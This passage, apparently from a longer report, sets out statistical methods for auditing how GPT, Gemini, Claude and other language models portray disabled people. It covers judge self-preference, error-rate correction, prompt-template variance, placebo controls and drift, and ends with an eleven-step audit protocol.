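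Other measurements of self-preference also differ by task and model version. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges gave higher scores to their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. Among judges that can process images, *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) reports relatively strong self-preference in Gemini 2.5 Pro and relatively little in GPT-4o. An auditor can't assume that GPT is always the most biased judge.

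*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested checklists of yes-or-no criteria, the format closest to harm labelling, with 12 models. Self-preference persisted even when a program could verify the right answer. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with more subjective criteria, the researchers compared each judge with a majority vote of five judges from different families and adjusted for each judge's general leniency. GPT-5 overrated itself by 4.6 points out of 100. The effect was stronger for criteria that describe a fault, as harm labels do.

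The same results show what can happen when a GPT model scores GPT against a Google model. Gemini was not in the study, but Google's Gemma 3 27B was. Relative to the majority vote, the choice of judge changed GPT-5's lead over Gemma as follows:

| Judge | Change in GPT-5's score | Change in Gemma's score | Change in GPT-5's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +4.6 | −2.6 | +7.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +1.9 | −0.1 | +2.0 |
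| Gemma 3 27B | −7.5 | −1.1 | −6.4 |

The lead differs by almost 14 points between the GPT-5 and Gemma judges. Self-preference can't be the whole explanation, because most of the smaller models in the study also underrated GPT-5, whether or not they came from Google. An auditor who used only one judge could not tell how much of the lead was due to the models being compared and how much was due to the judge.

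None of these studies had judges look for stereotypes, so they do not establish that a GPT judge overlooks ableism in GPT's writing. But it might if post-training has taught GPT models that "with the right tools" is a considerate thing to say about a disabled colleague. The same training that leads a GPT model to write the phrase may also lead a GPT judge to accept it.

In ABLEIST, leniency of this kind would have lowered GPT-4.1's scores, so it can't explain why GPT-4.1 had more tokenism and inspiration porn than Gemini, and the true gaps could be larger. It could partly explain why Gemini's managers doubted the candidate's competence more often than GPT-4.1's did. The Special Olympics comparison, which used GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, has a similar weakness.

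### Equal models with unequal scores

Suppose that models A and B each write 400 dialogues, and that 200 of each model's dialogues contain infantilisation. An AI judge raises no false alarms but misses the infantilisation in 10% of A's affected dialogues and 30% of B's, perhaps because B and the judge come from the same model family.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogues with the harm | 200 of 400 (50%) | 200 of 400 (50%) |
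| Missed by the judge | 20 | 60 |
| Counted by the judge | 180 (45%) | 140 (35%) |

The audit would report that A is 10 points worse. The standard error of the difference is about 3.5 points, so this false gap would be statistically significant. With ten times as many dialogues, the gap would still be 10 points and would look even more certain.

Anyone who knows the judge's error rates can undo the damage. If m is the share of real harms that the judge misses and f is the share of harmless texts that it flags, then

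observed rate = true rate × (1 − m) + (1 − true rate) × f

and solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate − f) / (1 − m − f)

With f = 0, A's corrected rate is 0.45/0.9 and B's is 0.35/0.7, both 50%. Using an average miss rate of 20% for both models would instead give 56.25% and 43.75%, increasing the false gap from 10 to 12.5 points.

Paired prompts solve only part of the problem. If the error rates are the same for disability and neutral texts, subtracting the neutral score removes the false alarms that the two have in common, but it leaves

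observed disability effect = true disability effect × (1 − m − f)

A true effect of 40 points in both models would appear as 36 in A and 28 in B.

### What an auditor can do about it

The correction needs separate error rates for each audited model, which can only come from people labelling a sample of that model's texts. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) takes a similar approach to self-preference in general, comparing a judge's scores for its own answers with "gold" judgements that stand in for the answers' real quality.

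ABLEIST already has human labels, but probably too few to compare the judge's miss rates between models. Spread evenly, its 165 labelled dialogues come to about 27 per model. Even if all 27 contained the harm, the difference between miss rates of 10% and 30% would be slightly under two standard errors. With 100 harmful dialogues per model, it would be more than three and a half. Annotators should not know which model wrote a text, and some of them should have the disability in question. Otherwise the correction only adjusts the judge to the research team's opinions.

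Hiding the models' names from an AI judge is easy but does little by itself to reduce self-preference. When Ansari and colleagues revealed the names, self-preference fell slightly, by 0.09 places, so most of it must come from the text. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) supports this. Ten models judged selections from a shared list of story constraints, which carry no writing style, and self-preference disappeared when the judges did not know the source. But the judges scored a selection higher when it was labelled as their own and lower when it was labelled as another model's, whether or not the label was true. An auditor should therefore remove any hint of authorship, such as a model referring to itself by name, but still expect some self-preference because of style.

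Using judges from several families helps more. In the study by Pombal and colleagues, a majority vote of five families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), four open-weight families judged pairs of answers, and changing the panel's composition altered 18.5% of the outcomes compared with a panel balanced by family.

They also show that differences in answer quality can make one judge wrongly look more biased than another. The Qwen judge supported Qwen's answers 16 points more than other answers, while the Yi judge showed no preference for Yi's, but Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest. When the researchers kept the answers fixed and compared judges, as Ansari's team did, both judges favoured their own family by 7.6 points.

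An auditor comparing GPT with Gemini can check for the same thing by having a judge from each family label all the texts. In this invented example, the figures are the shares of texts that each judge labels as infantilising:

| | GPT's texts | Gemini's texts | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT judge | 50% | 62% | Gemini worse by 12 points |
| Gemini judge | 60% | 56% | GPT worse by 4 points |

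The two results are 16 points apart. A difference in the judges' overall strictness can't explain this, because a stricter judge would raise both figures in its row by about the same amount. The 16 points are the two judges' favouritism added together, so an audit that ran this check would directly measure self-preference in bias scoring. Averaging the rows gives Gemini a 4-point disadvantage, but that is the true gap only if both judges favour their own family equally, which the medical rankings give reason to doubt. Finding the true gap requires the human-labelled sample, or at least a third judge from neither family.

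## Separating the model from the prompt

Even with a flawless scorer, an auditor would know only how each model responded to the prompts in the audit. A claim such as "Gemini 2.5 infantilises disabled people more than GPT-4.1 does" is also about prompts that nobody has tried. To support it, the auditor has to estimate how much of the measured gap would remain with different prompt templates.

### The five parts of a disability effect

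Let Y(m,p) be the disability effect that an audit measures for model m with template p. It is the sum of five parts:

Y(m,p) = μ + a(m) + b(p) + c(m,p) + e(m,p)

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| μ, overall mean | The average disability effect across all the models and templates |
| a(m), model | How far model m's own average lies above or below μ |
| b(p), template | How far template p raises or lowers the effect in every model |
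| c(m,p), model-by-prompt interaction | How far model m reacts to template p more or less strongly than the other parts predict |
| e(m,p), sampling noise | Luck in the particular replies that the auditor happened to get |

A claim about a model is a claim about a(m). With only one template, the auditor sees the sum and cannot tell the parts from one another. Giving two models the same template helps, because μ and b(p) cancel when the auditor subtracts one model's effect from the other's:

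Y(A,p) − Y(B,p) = [a(A) − a(B)] + [c(A,p) − c(B,p)] + noise

A template therefore harms the comparison if it makes only one model more patronising, but not if it does the same to every model.

In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues fitted the same equation to creativity scores. They asked 12 models for new uses of a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 runs of each. For the originality of the ideas, the choice of model explained 41% of the variation, the prompt 36%, the interaction between them 12% and run-to-run differences 11%. For the number of ideas, the model explained 51%, the prompt only 4% and run-to-run differences 34%. The prompt's share therefore depends heavily on what the auditor measures. Some of the ten prompts were designed to make the model more creative, so plain rewordings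 would probably matter less. Nobody seems to have published these shares for portrayals of disabled people.

### A worked example

The numbers below are invented. They are disability effects in percentage points, for two models and four templates, with no sampling noise.

| Template | Model A | Model B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. First day in a new job | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| 2. Chairing a meeting | 10 | 30 | −20 |
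| 3. Asking for directions | 30 | 40 | −10 |
| 4. Planning a holiday | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Average | 25 | 25 | 0 |

Both models average 25, so a(A) and a(B) are zero. Template 1 averages 30 across the two models, so its template part is +5. Model A's 40 is 25 + 0 + 5 + 10, where the last 10 is the interaction. An auditor who used only template 1 would measure correctly but wrongly conclude that A is the worse model by 20 points, and one who used only template 2 would wrongly conclude the same about B.

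The four differences have a standard deviation of about 18 points. With P templates, the standard error of the average difference is

SE = 18.3 / √P

which is 9 points for four templates. To get it down to 2.5 points, so that a true gap of about 5 would stand out, the auditor needs (18.3/2.5)², or roughly 53 templates. Even that figure is shaky, because four templates give a poor estimate of the standard deviation. If the differences follow a bell curve, the true value could be anywhere from 10 to 68 points, and the number of templates anywhere from 17 to more than 700. A pilot with 12 templates would narrow the range to between about 13 and 31 points, if it found the same standard deviation.

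More runs of the same templates cannot replace new ones. If the score is the share of replies with some harm, and the auditor runs each prompt R times, then in the worst case

SE = √(333/P + 10,000/(P × R))

The 333 is the square of 18.3, and the other term is sampling noise. Extra runs reduce only the noise, which depends on the total number of replies however the auditor divides them up. Each row of this table uses 16,000 replies:

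| Templates | Runs of each prompt | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,000 | 9.3 |
| 40 | 100 | 3.3 |
| 400 | 10 | 1.8 |

With four templates and unlimited runs, the standard error would still be 9.1.

The same trade-off appears in real data. Gan, Dong and Li (2026), in *BiAxisBias*, gave eight models 200 stereotyped statements, 20 of them about disability, in 401 templates that varied the task, the tone, the role the model played and whose view the statement expressed. They simulated small audits of 200 replies per model and compared the results with the average over the 360 templates that had a countable answer. Results from audits with one template differed from that average by 10.6 points and ranked 21% of model pairs in the wrong order. When the 200 replies were spread randomly across all the templates, the difference fell to 1.9 points and the share of misordered pairs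 to 5%. Balancing the kinds of template was hardly more accurate than spreading the replies randomly. Because the average came from the same pool of templates, the errors would probably be larger for a kind of prompt that the pool left out.

### How far scores move when the prompt changes

Rewording a question seems to matter less than changing the task. Gan and colleagues used five equivalent wordings to ask models whether they agreed with a statement, from "Do you agree with this statement?" to "Taking the statement as written, do you agree with it?" The answer changed at least once for 17% of model-statement pairs. But some answers change even when the wording doesn't. Across three wordings, 10.5% of answers changed on average, compared with 6.3% across three identical calls at a temperature of zero. Rewording moved the overall score by 6.5 points for Gemini 3 Flash, 10 for GPT-5.4 and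 13 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The ranking of the eight models was almost identical under four of the five wordings, though Claude's place varied from third to sixth.

The researchers then turned the same statements into four kinds of task. In 9 of the 28 pairs of models, which model stereotyped more depended on the task. In questions modelled on BBQ, GPT-5.4 chose the stereotyped answer 7 points less often than Llama 3 70B, but when asked which of two sentences was more natural, it chose the stereotyped one 24 points more often. GPT-5.4, Gemini and Claude stayed in the same order relative to one another across all four tasks. These results pool ten kinds of stereotype, so the order for disability alone could be different.

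The answer format can also reverse a ranking. Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, put 360 of BBQ's gender questions to three small open models. Mistral 7B was the most biased when it had to pick an option and the least biased when it could write freely, partly because free text let the models avoid a definite answer. Rearranging the options sometimes changed the apparent direction of a model's bias. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) also notes that reordering can alter model rankings, and *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) addresses this by presenting the options in both orders and reading the probability of each answer.

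Among older models, the prompt format could matter as much as the model. Hida, Kaneko and Okazaki (2024), in *Social Bias Evaluation for Large Language Models Requires Prompt Variations*, tested 12 open models with nine formats that differed only in the instruction and whether the option letters were capitals. On gender questions with a clear answer, when the prompt included four worked examples, changing the format moved a single model's bias score by 6 to 21 points on a scale from −100 to 100. The 12 models' own scores ranged only from about 0 to 12.

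Auditors also choose whether the model considers people one at a time or side by side. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2026) tested open models with questions about gender, race and religion in both forms. In one set of scenarios that offered people some advantage, Llama 3.1 70B treated men and women alike when it considered one person at a time, but chose the woman about 88% of the time when it had to pick between a man and a woman. Both designs can be sound and still give different results for the same model. Most disability audits with paired prompts present one person at a time, whereas Kamruzzaman and Kim made models pick one of three job candidates.

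Marcuzzi and colleagues also show that a stable score can be unfair. Across 54 prompt variants, telling models to reason step by step made the results more consistent, but it also made the preferences stronger in forced choices.

The language of the prompt also affects the results, so an audit in English supports claims only about English. Phutane and Vashistha (2025), in *Disability Across Cultures*, translated ableist comments into Hindi and had eight models rate them, including GPT-4, Gemini and Claude. All eight were more tolerant of ableism in Hindi. The four American models overestimated the harm, while the four Indian ones underestimated it. *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reviews research on other kinds of bias, which has found no single pattern across languages. Sun (2026), in *From Language to Country to Valence*, tested six models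 in four languages and found the most lopsided choices in Spanish for gender but in German for race and religion.

Some results change much less when the prompt is reworded. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) describes a test in which models rated the people of different places. Under every wording, GPT-6 Luna kept its ratings of intelligence and morality close to the middle of the scale, and another closed model gave lower intelligence ratings to places with high infant mortality. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports that average accuracy on MMLU, a test of knowledge, varied only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings. But a prompt's wording can affect a story about a disabled woman more than it can affect the answer to a question with a right answer.

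Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, compared the two sources of variation directly. They asked 12 models ten survey questions about values, with 30 rewordings of the instructions, and calculated

noise-to-signal ratio = (spread across runs + spread across rewordings) / spread between models

The ratio was above 1 for 49 of the 117 scorable combinations of model and question (42%), meaning that one run with one wording could not reliably distinguish the model from the average of the others. When asked how justifiable homosexuality is, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a different answer from its first one in 25 of 29 rewordings. Adding the two spreads overstates the noise somewhat, because independent errors partly cancel. Still, the result suggests that small gaps between models in a one-prompt audit deserve little trust, though large gaps may well be real.

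### Error bars that include the templates

The usual error bar reflects only the number of replies. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends comparing models question by question and treating related questions as a cluster rather than as independent evidence. Both methods suit paired prompts. In AccessEval, the nine disability questions that share a neutral counterpart would form one cluster.

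Neither step alone establishes which prompts the conclusion covers. *New Report*, guidance published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the fixed questions in a test from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second estimate has a wider error bar because the test contains only a sample of that population. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the fixed questions but not on the wider population.

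ABLEIST found a 34-point gap in tokenism between GPT-4.1 and Gemini using a single template. The gap is about seven standard errors, so chance cannot explain it for that template. The standard error for hiring conversations in general is unknown, because nobody can estimate how much the gap varies between templates from only one, however many dialogues it produces.

A mixed-effects model estimates these parts together. It treats some factors as fixed, meaning that the auditor cares about those particular ones, and others as random, meaning that they stand for a larger population. Messing recommends treating models as fixed and prompts as random. This suits a disability audit, which compares named models but uses templates only as examples of what people might ask. When the score is a yes-or-no label, the equation predicts the log-odds of a harm:

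log-odds = n(m,p) + D × [μ + a(m) + b(p) + c(m,p)]

Here n(m,p) is the baseline for the neutral prompt, and D is 1 for the disability prompt and 0 for the neutral one. The bracket contains the same terms as before, on a different scale. The choice of scale can affect the conclusion. For example, a rise from 50% to 60% and a rise from 90% to 93% both multiply the odds by about 1.5, but the first is 10 percentage points and the second is 3. An auditor should choose the scale before seeing the results, or report both.

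Ignoring these sources of error can make a result look too certain. In Messing's tests on safety ratings and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small, so an interval that should have been 10 points either way would have been reported as 3 to 5. The problem grows with more data, because adding items shrinks the reported error but not the error from using one prompt or one judge. In the safety test, the choice of judge accounted for 44% of the variance and the wording of the judge's instructions for under 0.5%, so an auditor with a limited budget might do better to add judges than to reword their instructions.

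With only one run per prompt, an auditor cannot separate the interaction between model and prompt from sampling noise, so *Brittlebench* (2026) treats its estimate of prompt sensitivity as an upper limit. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) shows that a mixed-effects model can change which rankings a reader should believe, but reports that its first attempt misspecified the random effects.

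### Left-handed characters and other controls

A disability prompt differs from its neutral pair in two ways. It mentions a disability, and it mentions something about the person. A placebo attribute separates the two. The auditor adds a third version of each template in which the character has a trait that should make no difference, such as being left-handed, and subtracts its effect:

effect beyond the placebo = (disability − neutral) − (placebo − neutral) = disability − placebo

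In this invented example, the figures are shares of stories in which other characters take over a task:

| | Neutral | Left-handed | Blind | Disability effect | Effect beyond the placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 15% | 40% | 30 points | 25 points |
| Model B | 10% | 30% | 42% | 32 points | 12 points |

The disability effects are almost equal, but model B builds a plot around any trait in the prompt, while model A does so mostly for blindness. Without the placebo, a developer might try to correct B's treatment of disability without realizing that the pattern is much broader.

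The placebo has to appear in the same place in the prompt, and in the same grammatical form, as the disability. One placebo is rarely enough. Left-handed people, for example, seldom need an employer to change anything, so a second placebo could involve a practical request unrelated to disability, such as a later start because of a long commute. If the managers a model portrays also fuss about the later start, some of their fuss about a screen reader is a reaction to requests in general.

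An audit also needs items on which the models should differ or should get something right. GPT-6 Luna's flat ratings could have meant that it was not really answering the questions. *Seeing Is Locating* rules this out with questions about temperature and infant mortality, on which the model's ratings tracked the facts. In a disability audit, the control might be a character who says outright that she wants help with a form. If a model's other characters never help her, their inaction is not evidence of respect for her independence.

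Comparing a model with itself gives the noise floor, which is the gap an audit can produce when there is no real difference. The auditor runs the same prompts twice on one version of the model, labels the two sets of replies as if they came from different models, and puts them through the same judge and analysis used to compare different models. A stricter test also splits the templates between the two sets. In the worked example, model A averages 35 points on templates 1 and 3 but 15 on templates 2 and 4, so this split would produce a 20-point gap between A and itself. Repeating such splits many times shows how large a gap between two real models must be before it counts as evidence of a difference.

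### Who writes the templates

An audit's templates should come from several sources. A model may find a prompt easier if a model from its own family wrote it, and the writer's idea of a typical scene limits what the audit can find. Auditors can test for these effects by having people, GPT, Gemini and Claude each write a quarter of the templates, then checking whether the ranking of models depends on who wrote them. The human writers should include disabled people, who know which everyday situations tend to go wrong.

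Someone then has to read the templates. Gan and colleagues reviewed 200 of the 800 task items they had converted from their statements and found critical faults in 17. Messing requires variants of a prompt to keep the same task, content, answer format and scoring. Changing any of these makes it a different test. Even a small change can matter. When Nguyen and Ahmad reworded a survey question about how important God is to ask about "the role of God", it went from the fifth noisiest of the ten questions to the noisiest.

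Audits should also count rewordings separately from templates. Fifty paraphrases of one hiring prompt show how models react to wording, but they cover only one situation. Since changing the task alters the ranking of models more than changing the wording does, audits should prioritize covering more situations, with two or three wordings of each.

### Correcting for many comparisons

An audit that compares every pair of six models on each of ABLEIST's eight harms makes 120 comparisons, because six models form 15 pairs. At the usual 5% significance threshold, about six of those comparisons would be significant by chance even if all the models were identical. An auditor who reported only those six would seem to have found real differences between families.

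The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. Here the threshold falls to 0.04%, so a gap has to reach about 3.5 standard errors instead of 2. GPT-4.1's gaps with Gemini, about seven standard errors in tokenism and four in inspiration porn, would both pass for ABLEIST's own template. The correction is stricter than necessary when comparisons overlap, as these do. An alternative is to test first whether the models differ overall, and to compare pairs only if they do. Naming a few main comparisons in advance and labeling the rest exploratory also helps.

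### From one version to a family

A result about GPT-4.1 applies to GPT models in general only if other GPT versions behave similarly. Earlier comparisons give little reason to assume they do. GPT-4o-mini's picture descriptions were much closer to Gemini's than to GPT-4o's. The two GPT models also differ in consistency. In Nguyen and Ahmad's survey, which queried both in the same way, noise exceeded the spread between models on six of ten questions for GPT-4o and on two for GPT-4o-mini.

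Model size is one reason results differ between models. Marcuzzi and colleagues studied 12 open models from families with at least two sizes. On three of their five gender benchmarks, larger models had clearly stronger preferences when choosing between two options (correlations of 0.69 to 0.82). Auditors who compared one company's flagship with another's budget model could mistake this effect of size for a difference between families.

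The variance model can handle families if the auditor splits the model part in two:

a(m) = family part + version part

An audit that tests only one version per family can't separate differences between families from differences between versions. Suppose versions within a family typically differ from the family's average by 10 points, and the auditor tests three versions from each of two families. The standard error of the difference between families is √(100/3 + 100/3), or about 8 points, even with unlimited templates. With so few versions, the difference would have to be about 23 points to be statistically significant.

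Developers release only a limited number of versions, so an auditor can also test every GPT and Gemini version on sale in a given month and limit the claim to those. This removes the error from sampling versions, but the claim doesn't cover the next release.

### The app and the API

Most published audits send prompts through an API, the interface that developers offer to programmers. For AccessEval, Panda and colleagues used a one-line system prompt and limited answers to 1,048 tokens. Someone who opens the same company's app may get different behaviour for several reasons:

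- The app's system prompt may cover tone, sensitive topics and how to talk about people.
- Its memory may include what the user said weeks ago, such as that she is blind, so that even a neutral question becomes a disability question.
- It may route some requests to a smaller or faster version, which matters when versions differ as much as GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini do.
- The company can change any of this without a new name or an announcement.

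Haase and colleagues point out that an API also provides a service rather than a bare model, bundling the model with the provider's default settings and sometimes a system prompt. They kept the defaults because the same temperature affects different models differently. For a disability audit, it is safest to run both the defaults and one common setting, each with several system prompts. In the schizophrenia study, one added sentence shifted Gemini's job recommendations by about as much as switching to Claude would have. A small matched sample from the apps, using new accounts with memory turned off, would show whether the API results also hold there.

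Silent updates can also change a model halfway through an audit. Nguyen and Ahmad recorded their collection dates for this reason. They also checked the commercial models against data from a later stage and saw no drift. Results do change over longer periods. In the autism study by Wodziński and colleagues, DALL-E and Stable Diffusion swapped places within a year, because of either new versions or silent changes. ABLEIST used the identifier "claude-3-7-sonnet-latest", which could in principle have pointed to different versions on different days.

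To detect drift, an auditor can run a fixed set of prompts on the first and last days of the audit. With 1,250 replies each time, the standard error of a change in the share of harmful replies is at most 2 percentage points. Nobody has settled who should keep checking after the audit ends. NIST (2026) reviewed how organisations monitor AI systems after release and heard repeated calls for more guidance.

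### What caused the difference

If a flawless audit found that Gemini infantilises disabled people 15 points more often than GPT, it still would not show why. The cause could be the web text used in training, the people who rated answers, a safety rule, the system prompt or the default temperature. Marcuzzi and colleagues say of their own results that tests limited to prompts and replies cannot identify the mechanism inside the model.

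Training data is a popular but sometimes weak explanation. Earlier researchers had attributed the Western values in GPT's survey answers to its training data. Nguyen and Ahmad found that three Chinese-developed Qwen models also landed on the side of the map associated with Western countries. AceGPT, which its developers had trained further for Arabic speakers, refused to answer so many questions that Nguyen and Ahmad could not place it. These results don't rule out an effect of training data, but they show that a model's origin is a poor guide to that effect.

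Open models allow a better test when the developer publishes checkpoints, which are copies saved at different stages of training. The auditor measures the disability effect in the base model, before post-training, and again in the finished one. For two models,

final gap = gap between the base models + (change in A − change in B)

where each change is the one that occurs during post-training. If two base models differ by 2 points and the finished versions by 15, post-training added 13. Both stages need the same story openings to continue, because otherwise a change in format could pass for an effect of training. Checkpoints from between the stages can narrow the cause further, for example to the step in which the model learns from ratings.

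An even stronger test would give two base models the same post-training, and give one base model two kinds of post-training. Marcuzzi and colleagues' data come close to the first half of this. Two of their models appear to be a Llama and a Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained further on its own model's reasoning. On BBQ's ambiguous gender questions, the gap between stereotyped and opposite choices was 0.26 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.06 for Qwen2.5 32B, and 0.24 for both models that DeepSeek had trained. This fits the idea that post-training can make different families alike. However, the Llama model that DeepSeek started from may have been a different version, and nobody has repeated the comparison for disability.

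Even a clear result from open models would explain only those models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could run the same test on their own checkpoints, but outsiders cannot.

### A short protocol

Common standards for this kind of work are still at an early stage. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* asked for comments on a first draft of general practices in early 2026. For a cross-model audit of disability portrayals, the steps above come down to these:

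1. Write down the claim first, including the versions, the language, the kinds of task, the disabilities and the main comparisons.
2. Record each version's exact identifier, the dates, the system prompt, the temperature and whether the replies come from an API or an app. Avoid identifiers that end in "latest".
3. Collect templates from disabled people, other writers and several model families. Cover many situations, with two or three wordings of each, and have people check them.
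4. Make a neutral, a disability and at least one placebo version of every template. Change the order of any options or candidates.
5. Run a pilot with a dozen or more templates, and use the spread of the differences between models to decide how many the full audit needs.
6. Run every prompt several times on every model. Repeat a fixed set of prompts at the start and the end to detect drift.
7. Hide the models' names from the scorers, use judges from more than one family, and check their errors for each model against labels from disabled people. Report abstentions separately.
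8. Compare at least one model with itself, and calculate what each score would show by chance.
9. Fit a mixed-effects model with templates as random and models as fixed. Correct for the number of comparisons.
10. For a claim about a family, test several versions of similar size and age from each developer. For agents that interact, also swap the models between the roles.
11. Publish the results for every template and version, along with the replies, so that others can add new templates and see whether the ranking holds.
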